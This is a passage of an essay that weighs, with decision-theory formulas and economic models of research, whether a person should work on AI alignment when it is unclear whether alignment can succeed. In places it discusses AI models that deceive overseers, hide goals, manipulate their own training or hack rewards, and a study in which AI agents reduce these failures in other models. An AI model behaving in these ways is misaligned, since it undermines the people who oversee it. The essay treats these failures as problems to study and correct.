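| g/a | Alignment is the better choice if s is below |
|---|---|
| 1.01 | about 1% |
| 1.11 | about 10% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

If "shown unlikely" means a probability below 50%, the solvability-first rule gives the right answer only for someone whose alignment work would do about twice as much good as her alternative, assuming alignment is solvable. A threshold of 10% suits someone whose alignment work would do about 11% more good. She should wait for proof that alignment is solvable only if her alignment work would do barely more good than the alternative. If it would do less good, she should choose the alternative even with that proof.

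The rule thus depends on an unstated assumption that alignment research would be only slightly better than other work even if it could succeed. This may be true for someone with little talent for research or an outstanding talent for something else. It is strange to assume it about everyone, given that the research might prevent human extinction.

The ratio of g to a also determines how much the accuracy of her estimate of s matters. If g is 100 times a and she raises her estimate of s from 20% to 60%, the expected value of a year of alignment work falls from 80a to 40a, and she should still choose alignment. If g is only twice a, the expected value falls from 1.6a to 0.8a, and she should do something else. Estimating a for a particular person is a separate problem, which comes up when comparing alignment with other altruistic work.

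Very large ratios of g to a are suspect. If g were a million times a, alignment research would be the better choice under the formula until s passed 99.9999%, and she could not have evidence precise enough to show whether her own s was slightly above or below that. Such a ratio can come from counting all future generations in g but only living people in a. Preventing an engineered pandemic might protect future generations too, in which case a is also much larger than it first appears.

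### When the alternative also depends on AI

So far we have assumed that the alternative to alignment work is equally valuable whatever happens with AI, which is unrealistic. Suppose she would otherwise treat children for malaria, and a misaligned AI will kill everyone in fifteen years. A child she saves now would live another fifteen years instead of perhaps sixty, so measured in years of life, her work does about a quarter as much good as it would if humanity survived.

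Let a_s be the value of a year of alternative work if strong misalignment is true, and a_0 its value if strong misalignment is false. The expected value of the alternative is then s × a_s + (1 − s) × a_0. Setting this against (1 − s)g and collecting terms, alignment wins when

s/(1 − s) < (g − a_0)/a_s.

The left-hand side is the odds of strong misalignment, so a probability of 90% gives odds of 9. If a_s and a_0 are equal, the condition reduces to the earlier one. Here are three illustrative cases, all with g = 10 and a_0 = 1:

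| Alternative work | a_s | Alignment wins if s is below |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria treatment, with lives cut short by AI | 0.25 | about 97% |
| Work whose value does not depend on AI | 1 | 90% |
| Persuading governments to delay dangerous AI | 9 | 50% |

The possibility of strong misalignment is a weak reason to switch from alignment to malaria work, because the catastrophe would undo much of the malaria work too. In the extreme case where a_s is zero, alignment work is worth more at any s below 100%, as long as g is greater than a_0. The possibility of strong misalignment is a much better reason to work on delay, since the hypothesis concerns only what happens if somebody builds the dangerous AI. This is consistent with MIRI's decision to turn from research to informing policymakers, and with Yampolskiy's interest in moratoriums.

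Alignment research might also do harm in a strong-misalignment world. It could not stop such AI from causing a catastrophe once built, but it could lead to the AI being built sooner. According to *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023), which ranks scenarios by the techniques sufficient to align powerful AI, a technique that falls short can make a system look aligned and more useful to customers. Companies may then develop it faster while its faults stay hidden. If a year of research does harm h in such a world, a_s + h replaces a_s in the condition. With g = 10, a_0 = 1, a_s = 1 and h = 2, the threshold drops from 90% to 75%. The size of h depends on the project. A better way to make chatbots agreeable probably carries more of this risk than a better way to detect deception. Because of this risk, treating alignment as easy in order to stay motivated can also be dangerous.

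### Why the value is low at both ends

The quantity g also has a weakness, because it averages over every world where strong misalignment is false, including easy worlds, where her work adds nothing. Let v be the good that a year of alignment research does in a research-sensitive world. Then the expected value of the year is v times the probability that the world is research-sensitive.

Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.3 for an easy world, 0.3 for a research-sensitive world and 0.4 for a strong-misalignment world. She then gets good news, which lowers her probability of a strong-misalignment world from 0.4 to 0.1.

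| | Easy | Research-sensitive | Strong misalignment | Value of a year's alignment work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3v |
| The news favours the easy world | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3v |
| The news favours the research-sensitive world | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6v |

If AI systems turned out to stay honest under ordinary training, however capable they became, humanity's prospects would be much better, but her research would be worth the same as before. If somebody instead discovered a promising technique that needed many years of testing, her research would be worth twice as much.

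In both cases s falls from 40% to 10%, so she would start under a solvability-first rule with a threshold between those figures. If her alternative is worth 0.4v a year, she should start only in the second case. The earlier formula still works, but g has to change along with s. When the news favours the easy world, g falls from 0.5v to 0.33v, which exactly cancels the fall in s. Someone who updates only s will wrongly think that her work has become more valuable.

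Multiplying averages leads to a similar mistake. Suppose she thinks the world is equally likely to be easy or strongly misaligned, with nothing in between. Researchers can then save none of the future, because the easy world is safe without their work and alignment is not achievable in the strongly misaligned one. But if she multiplies her 50% risk of catastrophe by her 50% chance that alignment is achievable, she will wrongly conclude that they could save a quarter of it.

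The best alternative to alignment work depends on whether alignment is easy or extremely hard. For easy scenarios, *Ten Levels* recommends moving resources towards addressing AI misuse, economic effects and geopolitics. For the most pessimistic scenarios, it recommends rigorous testing of frontier systems, which would demonstrate the danger and build support for stopping. It gives technical alignment work a larger share of resources in intermediate scenarios than at either extreme.

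### The opposite rule

Some people think alignment deserves priority only once somebody has shown that catastrophic misalignment is likely. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call catastrophic misalignment "(by far) the most speculative" of the risks they discuss. They consider a risk speculative if it may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They want policymakers to reduce that uncertainty and to rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as better cybersecurity, which also protect against human attackers.

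They are optimistic because organisations test a technology on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. A robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would be sent back for repair long before anyone let it run a factory. Deceptive AI could pass such tests, but they regard deception as an engineering problem for developers to solve during development. They are "not against model alignment", and their advice is about policy, not careers. The full rule is therefore stronger than anything they say, though a reader could easily infer it from their argument.

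Others have gone further in expecting alignment to be easy. In *Alignment will happen by default* (2025), Adrià Garriga-Alonso writes that "intent-alignment is basically happening", though he is not completely convinced. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argues that AI is very unlikely to behave well in training just so it can pursue other goals later, and that this is a reason to reconsider research priorities.

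They are right that easiness counts against more alignment research. But an easy world can be very probable without making the research a bad choice. Take an illustrative 90% for the easy world, 8% for the research-sensitive world and 2% for strong misalignment. If v is 100 times a, a year of alignment work is still worth 8a. Writing q for the probability of a research-sensitive world, she should choose alignment when

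q > a/v.

If v is 100 times a, a q of 1% is enough to justify the work. The solvability-first rule requires a low probability of strong misalignment, and the opposite rule requires a low probability of an easy world. A person could meet either requirement when q is close to zero, or meet neither when q is large enough to justify the work.

The opposite rule, doing alignment research only once catastrophe is more likely than not, would be strict. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, in early 2024 Evan Hubinger considered three ways training might produce a misaligned model and put their chances of becoming catastrophic at 5–10%, 10–15% and 20–25%. Even if no two of them could happen together, these chances would add up to at most 50%. Under that rule, Hubinger should have worked on something else, even though he led an alignment team.

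Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the whole method. They say probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there is neither a record of similar events nor a precise model to calculate from, so forecasters' figures often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason not to trust a claim that s is 37%, but the break-even condition requires much less precision. If g is 100 times a, she needs to know only whether s is below 99%. If g is 1.5 times a, the choice is close and she loses little by choosing wrong. The objection is a bigger problem for her estimate of g, which the formula cannot supply. Both rules also depend on probabilities, since judging whether something is likely requires at least a rough one.

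In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies that speculative risks can't be clearly separated from other risks. Narayanan and Kapoor give nuclear war as an example of a risk that isn't speculative, but forecasters disagree about that too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter at 40% or more. The group also recalls early March 2020, when some commentators thought a COVID-19 pandemic too speculative to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions. One well-chosen example can't show how often such worries come true, and the group also mentions the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, which proved unfounded. But the group doesn't need the COVID-19 example to argue that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if one were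 certain of safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Waiting was sensible because the answer would come years before the impact. Waiting may not be as sensible with AI. Jan Leike told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", since current models aren't really superhuman. If the decisive evidence comes only from superhuman models, it may arrive too late for anyone to begin a research programme.

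### Not knowing the difficulty within a factor of a thousand

The three worlds can correspond to different values of a single unknown number, the amount of work that alignment requires. Cotton-Barratt models research problems this way. Each problem has a difficulty D, which nobody knows in advance. People solve the problem once they have put in D units of work, and they gain nothing from their work until then.

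His model is for cases of deep ignorance, where a person would not put more than about 30% on any single tenfold range of difficulty. She might find it about as plausible that alignment needs between 10,000 and 100,000 researcher-years as that it needs between 1 million and 10 million. Her probability is then spread roughly evenly over orders of magnitude. Each doubling of the total work covers the same share of the possibilities, whether it takes the field from 10,000 to 20,000 researcher-years or from 1 million to 2 million. If x is the least work that could be enough and y the most that could be necessary, the chance of success by the time the total reaches z is

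ln(z/x) / ln(y/x),

where ln is the natural logarithm. These are called logarithmic returns. The second 10,000 years of work are worth as much as the next 20,000 after them, so the value of one extra year falls in proportion to the total.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) estimates that alignment work so far totals between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years, with a middle value of about 10,000. These estimates came from language models, so even the range is uncertain. Suppose the true number is 10,000. Since that work has not solved the problem, D must be higher. Suppose also that D could be as high as 100 million, that everyone else will have brought the total to 20,000 by the time dangerous AI arrives, and that humanity's largest possible effort would bring the total to 1 million. All of these assumptions are illustrative.

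| Researcher-years that alignment needs | Probability | Kind of world |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 7.5% | Easy |
| 20,000 to 1 million | 42.5% | Research-sensitive |
| 1 million to 100 million | 50% | Strong misalignment |

Strong misalignment is as likely as not here, but extra research could still do a lot. One person, however, could not shift most of the probability that depends on research. Her ten years would raise the total from 20,000 years to 20,010 and the chance of success by about 1 in 18,400. If failure meant the death of eight billion people, that would save about 430,000 lives in expectation, roughly a seventh of the figure in the first section's example. The 1-in-18,400 figure already accounts for the half of the range that nobody can reach, so she should not multiply it by 1 − s again.

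A large error in the upper limit on how much work alignment could need makes little difference. Raising that limit from 100 million to 10 billion researcher-years lowers her chance of making the difference by only a third. By contrast, a chance that alignment is impossible, however much effort goes into it, reduces the value of her work in proportion. A 20% chance removes a fifth of that value, and a 99% chance removes nearly all of it.

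Cotton-Barratt makes the same point about research problems in general, and his estimate for nuclear fusion can illustrate it. He guesses that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion research, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. In his simplest formula, the benefit of an extra dollar is 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × ln 100), or about $22. If the 50% chance required spending to grow a millionfold, the benefit would still be about $7. If the chance of success after hundredfold growth were 5% instead of 50%, the benefit would fall to about $2. Delay matters less for fusion than for alignment, because a reactor that arrives ten years late is still useful.

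Alignment may be a collection of many problems, with no single threshold. Cotton-Barratt argues that returns are roughly logarithmic in that case too. If a field has about the same number of problems in each tenfold band of difficulty, and the harder ones are no more valuable on average, each band takes ten times as much work to solve as the one before and yields about the same benefit. He tested this with a simple model of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, with researchers dividing their effort evenly among those still unsolved. Between 200 and 1,000 units of work, the value of an extra unit fell by a factor of about 4, compared with 5 under logarithmic returns. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, it fell by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 2, because few problems were left and each got more attention. The logarithmic approximation is least accurate at the beginning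 and end of a field, and many people think alignment is still near its beginning.

### Best guesses can mislead in both directions

People often reason from a single best guess about difficulty. Suppose someone guesses that alignment needs 25,000 researcher-years and expects the field to reach 20,000 in time. She concludes that 5,000 more researcher-years would save the world. A pessimist who guesses that alignment needs 5 million concludes that the same extra work would be useless.

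With the spread of probabilities in the example above, the push would raise the chance of success by about 2.4 percentage points. The optimist overestimates its value by a factor of about forty, and the pessimist sees no value in it. Both may have reasonable best guesses, but they ignore how far off those guesses could be. This mistake could explain much of the despair about alignment and some of the enthusiasm.

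Thomas Kwa makes a related argument in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022). He defines tractability as the expected fraction of a problem that would be solved by doubling the resources spent on it, and takes 10% as a typical value. A problem ten times as tractable would be solved after one doubling, and people seldom find an important, neglected problem that is so easy. A problem a tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10%. He thinks most solvable problems would do better than that. For example, with a thousand times the resources, humanity would surely have more than a 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars. So most problems lie within a factor of ten of the typical value. In the example above, the next doubling of alignment work has a 7.5% chance of success, which is close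 to that value.

If Kwa is right, the difficulty of alignment can reduce g only so far. Someone who thinks alignment is 300 times as important as another cause but 100 times less tractable is making a very strong claim about tractability and needs a specific reason for it. Kwa derives his range by assuming logarithmic returns, so the range isn't independent evidence for them. To suggest that the assumption is reasonable, he notes that mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year while the number of mathematicians grows exponentially.

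### When the model fails

Logarithmic returns are an assumption for when little is known about a problem, so someone who knows something about its structure should use that knowledge instead. A reader of Kwa's essay gives the example of the COVID-19 vaccine. Early in 2020 almost nobody had spent anything on one, but increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved nothing, since neither sum could pay for vaccinating billions of people. Increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference. Alignment could also need a large minimum amount of work before it produces results, perhaps because any method needs years of testing on very large models. In that case, early research would be valuable mainly for what it made possible later.

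In other cases returns are close to linear. Kwa's example is a pile of rubbish in a backyard, where each truckload takes about as much work to remove as the last. Returns would be different again if people knew a method that would certainly work after 100,000 researcher-years. The probability of success would jump at that point, so an extra year of work would be worth most to a field that expected to fall just short of it.

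The two of Kwa's exceptions that matter most here are problems that are impossible in theory, which the model has to treat separately, and problems that nobody knows how to begin. On the second, he quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because "we do not have an attack". Even if teleportation is possible, an extra year of work on it is worth far less than the model would predict.

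People disagree about whether alignment belongs in that category. Another reader of Kwa's essay reports that Rob Bensinger said MIRI sees no "promising angle of attack on the core problem". But Hubinger lists nine lines of research that he thinks lead towards the hard parts, including reading a model's internal reasoning and deliberately building small misaligned models to practise on. He may be wrong, but nobody could write such a list for teleportation. This evidence is too weak to show whether alignment has the near-zero tractability of a problem with no line of attack.

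The model also treats every year of work as equal, whoever does it and whatever they work on. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years and that rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took about 3.5 million. P versus NP has had only 3,000 to 6,000, but nobody thinks it is an easier problem than steam engine safety. Few people are able to work on it, and hiring a hundred thousand engineers would not solve it. The post predicts that alignment will be more like air or nuclear safety, where people add precautions one at a time until the system is safe enough, but it does not rule out that alignment needs a new idea first.

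If alignment does need a new idea, most of the 10,000 years of past work may not count towards D. The relevant total might be only a few hundred years. Because the value of an extra year is inversely proportional to that total, a year on the right approach could be worth far more than the model implies, while a year on the wrong approach would be worth nothing. For someone choosing a career, the choice of research programme could then matter more than the average value of alignment research.

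## When it pays to find out before working

The break-even rule treats the choice between alignment and other work as one decision that lasts ten years. In practice, a person may learn something along the way and can change her mind. A supporter of the solvability-first rule could grant that alignment is a good bet today and still argue for waiting until people know more.

The value of information is how much a person expects it to improve their decision. This value is often zero. For example, even an accurate traffic report has no value to a driver who will take the motorway whatever the traffic is like.

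### When the answer will come anyway

As an illustration, suppose a researcher has ten years to work and puts the probability of strong misalignment, s, at 50%. A year of alignment research does 4 units of good if strong misalignment is false, and a year of her alternative work does 1 unit either way. In two years, whatever she does, everyone will learn for certain whether strong misalignment is true.

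Until she learns the answer, a year of alignment research does 0.5 × 4 = 2 units of good in expectation. Afterwards she will do 4 units a year if research can help and 1 if it can't, which averages 2.5.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected good |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative work throughout | 10 × 1 | 10 |
| Alignment throughout | 10 × 2 | 20 |
| Alternative work until the answer, then the better option | 2 × 1 + 8 × 2.5 | 22 |
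| Alignment until the answer, then the better option | 2 × 2 + 8 × 2.5 | 24 |

The answer is worth 4 units to her, the difference between 24 and 20. But she can use it just as well if she spends the two years on alignment, so waiting loses her 2 units and gains her nothing. Waiting is still better than committing to alignment for all ten years, by 22 units to 20, which may be why it looks prudent. If the answer took five years instead of two, waiting for it would be worth only 17.5 units, less than the 20 she would get by working on alignment throughout and ignoring the answer.

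Waiting makes more sense if starting alignment work costs her something she can't get back. Call this cost K, in the same units. If she starts now, she pays K for certain and expects 24 − K. If she waits, she pays it only if the news is good, and expects 22 − K/2. Waiting is better once K is above 4, which is as much good as she would do in four years of alternative work. (If K is above 24, she should never start.) More generally, waiting n years costs her n × [(1 − s)g − a] and saves her s × K on average, so as long as alignment would still be worth starting after good news, she should wait when

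s × K > n × [(1 − s)g − a].

The time it takes to retrain is no reason to wait. Suppose she needs three years of study before she can do useful alignment research. If she starts now and the news is good, she has seven productive years and does 28 units of good. If the news is bad, she has lost two years and does 8. If she waits, she does 22 units if the news is good and 10 if it is bad. Starting now averages 18 and waiting averages 16, the same 2-unit gap as before. If the news is good, she has to study either way, and starting early gives her more years to use what she learned.

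She has more reason to wait if switching would take more than her time, such as having to pay tuition fees or give up a job she could never get back. In the original example, if leaving her present job meant she could return only to work worth less than 0.5 units a year, she should stay until she has the answer.

Companies face the same choice when they decide whether to build a factory. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 this year, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. With interest at 10%, building now is worth $300 after costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. The company should wait, even though the factory would be profitable on average, because it can't get its $800 back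 if the price falls.

The extra value of keeping a choice open is called option value. According to *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), a company that invests whenever the benefits exceed the costs doesn't properly account for option value. In *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck built a general theory of investment around decisions that companies cannot undo and uncertainty that never fully goes away.

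Option value does favor delay, but mostly when a decision is hard to reverse. A company that builds a factory too early is stuck with it, whereas a person who leaves alignment research after two years has lost only those two years. Pindyck adds that irreversibility matters less when there is little time to delay or when delay is expensive, as with a patent that is about to expire. If dangerous AI is coming, alignment research also has a limited time in which it can help.

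### When only the work can bring the answer

The example so far assumes that she will learn whether strong misalignment can be ruled out no matter what she works on. If only alignment research can answer that question and everyone waits for the answer before doing any, it never comes. Someone who planned to wait two years then spends all ten on alternative work.

*Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) separates uncertainty about prices from uncertainty about how hard a project is. Steel prices change whether or not a company is building anything, so it can learn about them by waiting. In the paper's model, a company learns how hard a project is only by working on it, so uncertainty about difficulty gives it no reason to wait.

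In one of his examples, the first phase of a project costs $1. There is a 50% chance that this finishes the job and a 50% chance that the company has to spend another $4. The finished project is worth $2.80. If the company commits to finishing, its expected cost is $3, so it loses $0.20 on average. If it instead pays for the first phase and stops when the job isn't finished, it gains 0.5 × $2.80 − $1 = $0.40 on average, so it should begin.

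The same reasoning can justify starting alignment research when the break-even rule says not to. With g = 4 and a = 1, the rule favours alignment only if s is below 75%. Suppose s is 80%, and the question can be settled only by doing two years of alignment research. If the researcher does those two years and switches to alternative work if the news is bad, she can expect 2 × 0.8 + 8 × 1.6 = 14.4 units, compared with 10 from doing alternative work throughout. Trying alignment first is better whenever s is below about 94%.

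One person is very unlikely to settle the question in two years, but if she did, everyone else would benefit from the answer too. Suppose she has a 1-in-1,000 chance of settling it, and 5,000 other people who face the same choice would each do 4 more units of good if they knew the answer. The information alone is then worth 20 units in expectation, twice what she would achieve in ten years of alternative work.

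A company would ignore most of that benefit. Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, studied whether the US government should subsidise liquid fuel made from coal. Estimates of its production cost ranged from $24 to $80 a barrel. The first company to build a large plant would reduce that uncertainty for the whole industry but receive only a fraction of the resulting profits, so it might not build even when the benefits to society justified it. The three economists considered this the only convincing argument for a subsidy. An altruist doesn't have this reason to let others go first, because she cares about the good they do with what she learns.

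They also thought the government should have asked whether the fuel looked promising enough "to make taking a further look worth while", rather than whether to launch a crash programme. Using data from 1980, they estimated that a $10 billion development programme was worth continuing as long as the expected cost of the fuel was no more than $11 a barrel above the price of oil. The government could rationally pay for research into an industry it expected to lose money, because it would build the industry only if the research showed that the fuel was cheap.

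Alignment research can be reviewed in the same way. A person can work on it for two years and then decide whether to continue for another two, and a funder can do the same with grants. Neither needs to know at the start that the problem is solvable.

### When a separate test should come first

Sometimes people can learn the answer from a test that is separate from the work. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) gives the example of an oil company that can run a seismographic survey before it builds a rig. The survey produces no oil, but it is much cheaper than a rig and may show that there is no point in building one.

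In a similar example from Pindyck, the widget factory costs $1,200 and the company can build it only this year. Building it would lose the company $100 on average. But if the company can spend $50 on a market study that reveals next year's price, it can build only if the price will rise. The study and the factory together are then worth $150 on average.

The study is cheap and always right, and it finishes while there is still time to build. The company can do it before starting construction, which could not be reversed. More generally, checking first is the right policy when the test is reliable, takes little time and few resources, and is separate from the main work, and when starting the main work takes a lot of resources or is hard to undo.

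The value of a test depends heavily on its reliability. Suppose that in the original example, where s is 50%, the answer in two years comes from a test that is right only 80% of the time. After an encouraging result, s falls to 20% and a year of alignment research is worth 3.2 units. After a discouraging one, s rises to 80% and alignment is worth 0.8, so she should switch to her alternative. She will average 2.1 units a year after the test, compared with 2 without it. Over the remaining eight years, the test therefore adds 0.8 units, compared with 4 for a perfect test. If she does alternative work while she waits, she can expect 18.8 units in total, less than the 20 she would get by ignoring the test.

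At 75% reliability the test is worthless to her, because alignment would still be at least as good as her alternative after a discouraging result. If g were 100 times a, the test would have to be right more than 99% of the time for a discouraging result to change her mind. Information is worth most to people whose options are nearly equal, and Roberts and Weitzman reach the same conclusion about a planner choosing between a coal and a nuclear power station. So people have the best reason to investigate solvability first if alignment research is only slightly better or worse for them than something else.

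When people have to investigate before they commit, they should not always start with the option that looks best. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes an organisation that can research two new technologies but will use only one. Alpha will save it either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. It also costs more to research and takes twice as long. After research costs and interest, researching alpha alone has an expected value of 55.5, compared with 19.7 for omega alone.

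Even so, the organisation should research omega first. If omega succeeds, there is no need to research alpha, and if omega fails, alpha is still available. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. The difference is small, but it shows that an option with a low chance of success can be worth trying first when success would be worth a lot and there is a fallback. Alignment research looks a lot like omega, and treating malaria looks a lot like alpha.

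The comparison with Weitzman's model is limited in two ways. First, he lists a binding deadline among the things the model leaves out, and the researcher here has one. Second, nobody in his model can use a technology without researching it first, which resembles the solvability-first rule. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) removes that restriction. A person can then take an option without inspecting it, which saves the effort of inspecting it but means she might be disappointed. This can change both the best order of inspection and the best time to stop. Starting alignment research without knowing whether the problem is solvable is this kind of choice, and it can be a good one.

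### Does alignment meet the conditions?

Some tests of alignment's difficulty take few resources. A few mathematicians can look for impossibility proofs, and researchers can run experiments on small models. But these tests are not decisive. The only sure way to test an alignment method on a superintelligence is to build one, and a failure might kill everybody.

The decisive evidence may also come late. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger argues that one of the main difficulties will be overseeing systems whose work people can no longer check for themselves. When he wrote it, he thought researchers had not really met this difficulty yet. They sometimes used models to help them read transcripts, but only because the transcripts were so long, and they could still understand what the models were doing. Success at overseeing models that people can understand is weak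 evidence about models that nobody can understand directly.

Reliability is therefore doubtful. The illustrative safety test in the first section lowered s only from 30% to 28%, and a test like that would rarely change anyone's choice of career.

Testing whether strong misalignment can be ruled out is also hard to separate from alignment research itself. When researchers search a model for hidden goals, they learn whether it has any, and they get better at finding them. When they train a model to be honest and it starts lying in a new situation, they learn something about how hard alignment is by attempting it. Impossibility proofs are the clearest exception, since a mathematician can work on one without improving any AI system. Gathering most of the other evidence requires doing some of the alignment work.

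Trying alignment research is riskier for some people than for others. A programmer who tries it for two years can usually go back to programming, and may have learned something useful. A surgeon, or somebody who runs a successful malaria charity and has no obvious successor, has more to lose. They might be right to wait for better evidence, or to try alignment research part-time first.

The theory of irreversible investment applies best to the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all. A company cannot undo a catastrophe, and if it waits, it can learn from other people's safety research. It will learn much less if nobody does that research in the meantime.

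### Studying the difficulty directly

The solvability-first rule is right that people would benefit from knowing how hard alignment is. Some people in the field draw the more useful conclusion that researchers should study this difficulty directly. They consider this among the most important research directions at present, and think it may matter more in the short term than work on how to align AI systems.

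The proposal measures difficulty by dividing one number of years by another. The first is how long humanity would need to build aligned AGI if it refused to build any AGI until it was more than 95% confident of its safety. The second is how long it will be until somebody builds AGI on the world's present course. If the careful route would take fifteen years and the present course takes ten, the ratio is 1.5.

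A ratio near 1 means that safety adds almost no time. When the proposal appeared, its proponent thought that some machine-learning researchers believed the ratio was near 1, that the leading AI companies implied ratios of about 1.1 to 1.5, and that many people at MIRI took seriously a ratio of 2 or far more. There was little direct evidence for any of these views. Much of the uncertainty was Knightian, meaning that nobody had a good basis for assigning probabilities.

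The ratio is useful because it turns a vague disagreement into one about years, but it doesn't measure strong misalignment, since it depends on AI timelines as well as on alignment. If AGI were five years away instead of ten and the careful route still took fifteen, the ratio would double to 3, although the technical problem would be no harder. A ratio above 1 also doesn't show that catastrophe is certain on the present course. Developers might build an aligned system while only 60% confident that it was aligned, and more research might make that outcome more likely.

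The proposal's most important claim is that finding out how hard alignment is could be much easier than solving it, even if alignment is very hard. This is plausible, since people often recognise a hard problem long before they can solve it. Pessimists expect, for example, that AI will behave differently in situations unlike its training, that it will learn to deceive its overseers, or that its abilities will suddenly outgrow its good behaviour. If they are right, small and harmless systems might already show some of these effects. Researchers could therefore state each side's theory precisely enough to predict what a particular small system will do, and look for experiments where the predictions differ. They could also try to produce the feared failures on purpose, such as a model that manipulates its own training.

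Earlier attempts to find predictions on which optimists and pessimists disagree had not gone very well, according to the proposal itself. Its proponent gave only about a 60% chance that its claims were largely correct.

Researchers could learn how hard alignment is with less effort by solving the easy problems first and watching how fast progress slows on harder ones. But progress on the easy problems may reveal very little about the hard ones. Developers can make a chatbot polite by correcting it thousands of times, but this doesn't show whether a system much cleverer than its overseers will remain honest when they can't check its work. Steady progress would be more informative if each problem were slightly harder than the one before and researchers could tell when they had really solved one. Even then, a single missing idea could block the whole field after years of apparent success. Roberts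 and Weitzman make a related assumption in their theory, that small amounts of information change beliefs only slightly, and they say it fails when research can produce sudden breakthroughs.

Looking for the causes of failure in small systems avoids part of this objection, because researchers study the hard problems from the start. But they still have to infer what large systems will do. Aircraft designers learn a lot from scale models in wind tunnels because they know how the forces on a model relate to the forces on a full-sized aircraft. Nobody has an equally good theory of how deception in a small AI system relates to deception in a superintelligence, and a small system that doesn't deceive anyone may just not be clever enough to do it.

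Finding a failure doesn't show that strong misalignment is true. If researchers find that ordinary training often produces deceptive models, they have evidence that misalignment is the default. But they don't know whether better training would prevent it, and the natural way to find out is to try it. So with this kind of research, it is easier to show how much danger there is than to show that alignment research is futile.

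Finding out how hard alignment is could be extremely valuable, because it might change what governments and companies do. If they all knew that alignment would take another fifty years, they would have a strong reason to stop anyone from building AGI, which many of them would consider too drastic while the difficulty is uncertain. They would need evidence that people outside the field could check. *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, an essay from before ChatGPT that its author no longer endorses, makes this point well. It adds that people also need to know if the pessimists are wrong, because most ways to delay AI have serious downsides and false alarms do harm. A reader replied that good news might be less useful than bad news unless it also showed why the pessimists were wrong, because researchers wouldn't otherwise know where to direct their efforts.

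Unlike alignment research, research into the difficulty can do good even if strong misalignment is true, as long as the results come early enough for people to act on them. Suppose a year of it is worth 2 units whether or not strong misalignment is true, while a year of alignment research is worth 4 if it is false and nothing if it is true. The two are equally good when s is 50%, and if s is higher she should study the difficulty. The 2 units are illustrative, and they depend on somebody listening to the result. If governments and companies would build AGI whatever the evidence showed, her year would be worth much less if strong misalignment is true, which is when the warning matters most.

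## What results of 2025 and 2026 show about whether alignment can succeed

There is already some evidence about how hard alignment is, mostly because companies keep building and testing new models. A person deciding how to spend ten years needs to know whether any of it should change her estimate of s, the probability of strong misalignment.

As with the safety test in the first section, how much a result should change s depends on how likely that result is if strong misalignment is false and how likely it is if strong misalignment is true. Dividing the first chance by the second gives a ratio. A ratio above 1 lowers s, and a ratio below 1 raises it. Nobody can measure these chances, so all the ratios in this section are illustrative judgements, and the reasons behind them matter more than the numbers.

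### AI systems that do alignment research

One of the more hopeful results comes from an attempt to automate alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored).

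Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train a small open model with it for about half an hour and get a score. The score measured how far the method had moved the model from its original performance towards a perfect one, so raising a model from 60% to 80% on a test counted as closing half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests using a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent could not do well by fixing one test and neglecting the others.

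For all ten failures, the best method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the improvements were often partial. In two runs of the full system on sycophancy, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each developing a method. The humans worked on seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human idea for each, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because only they could revise their ideas. Each agent score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it was luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human $150, so even mediocre agents could add a lot of research.

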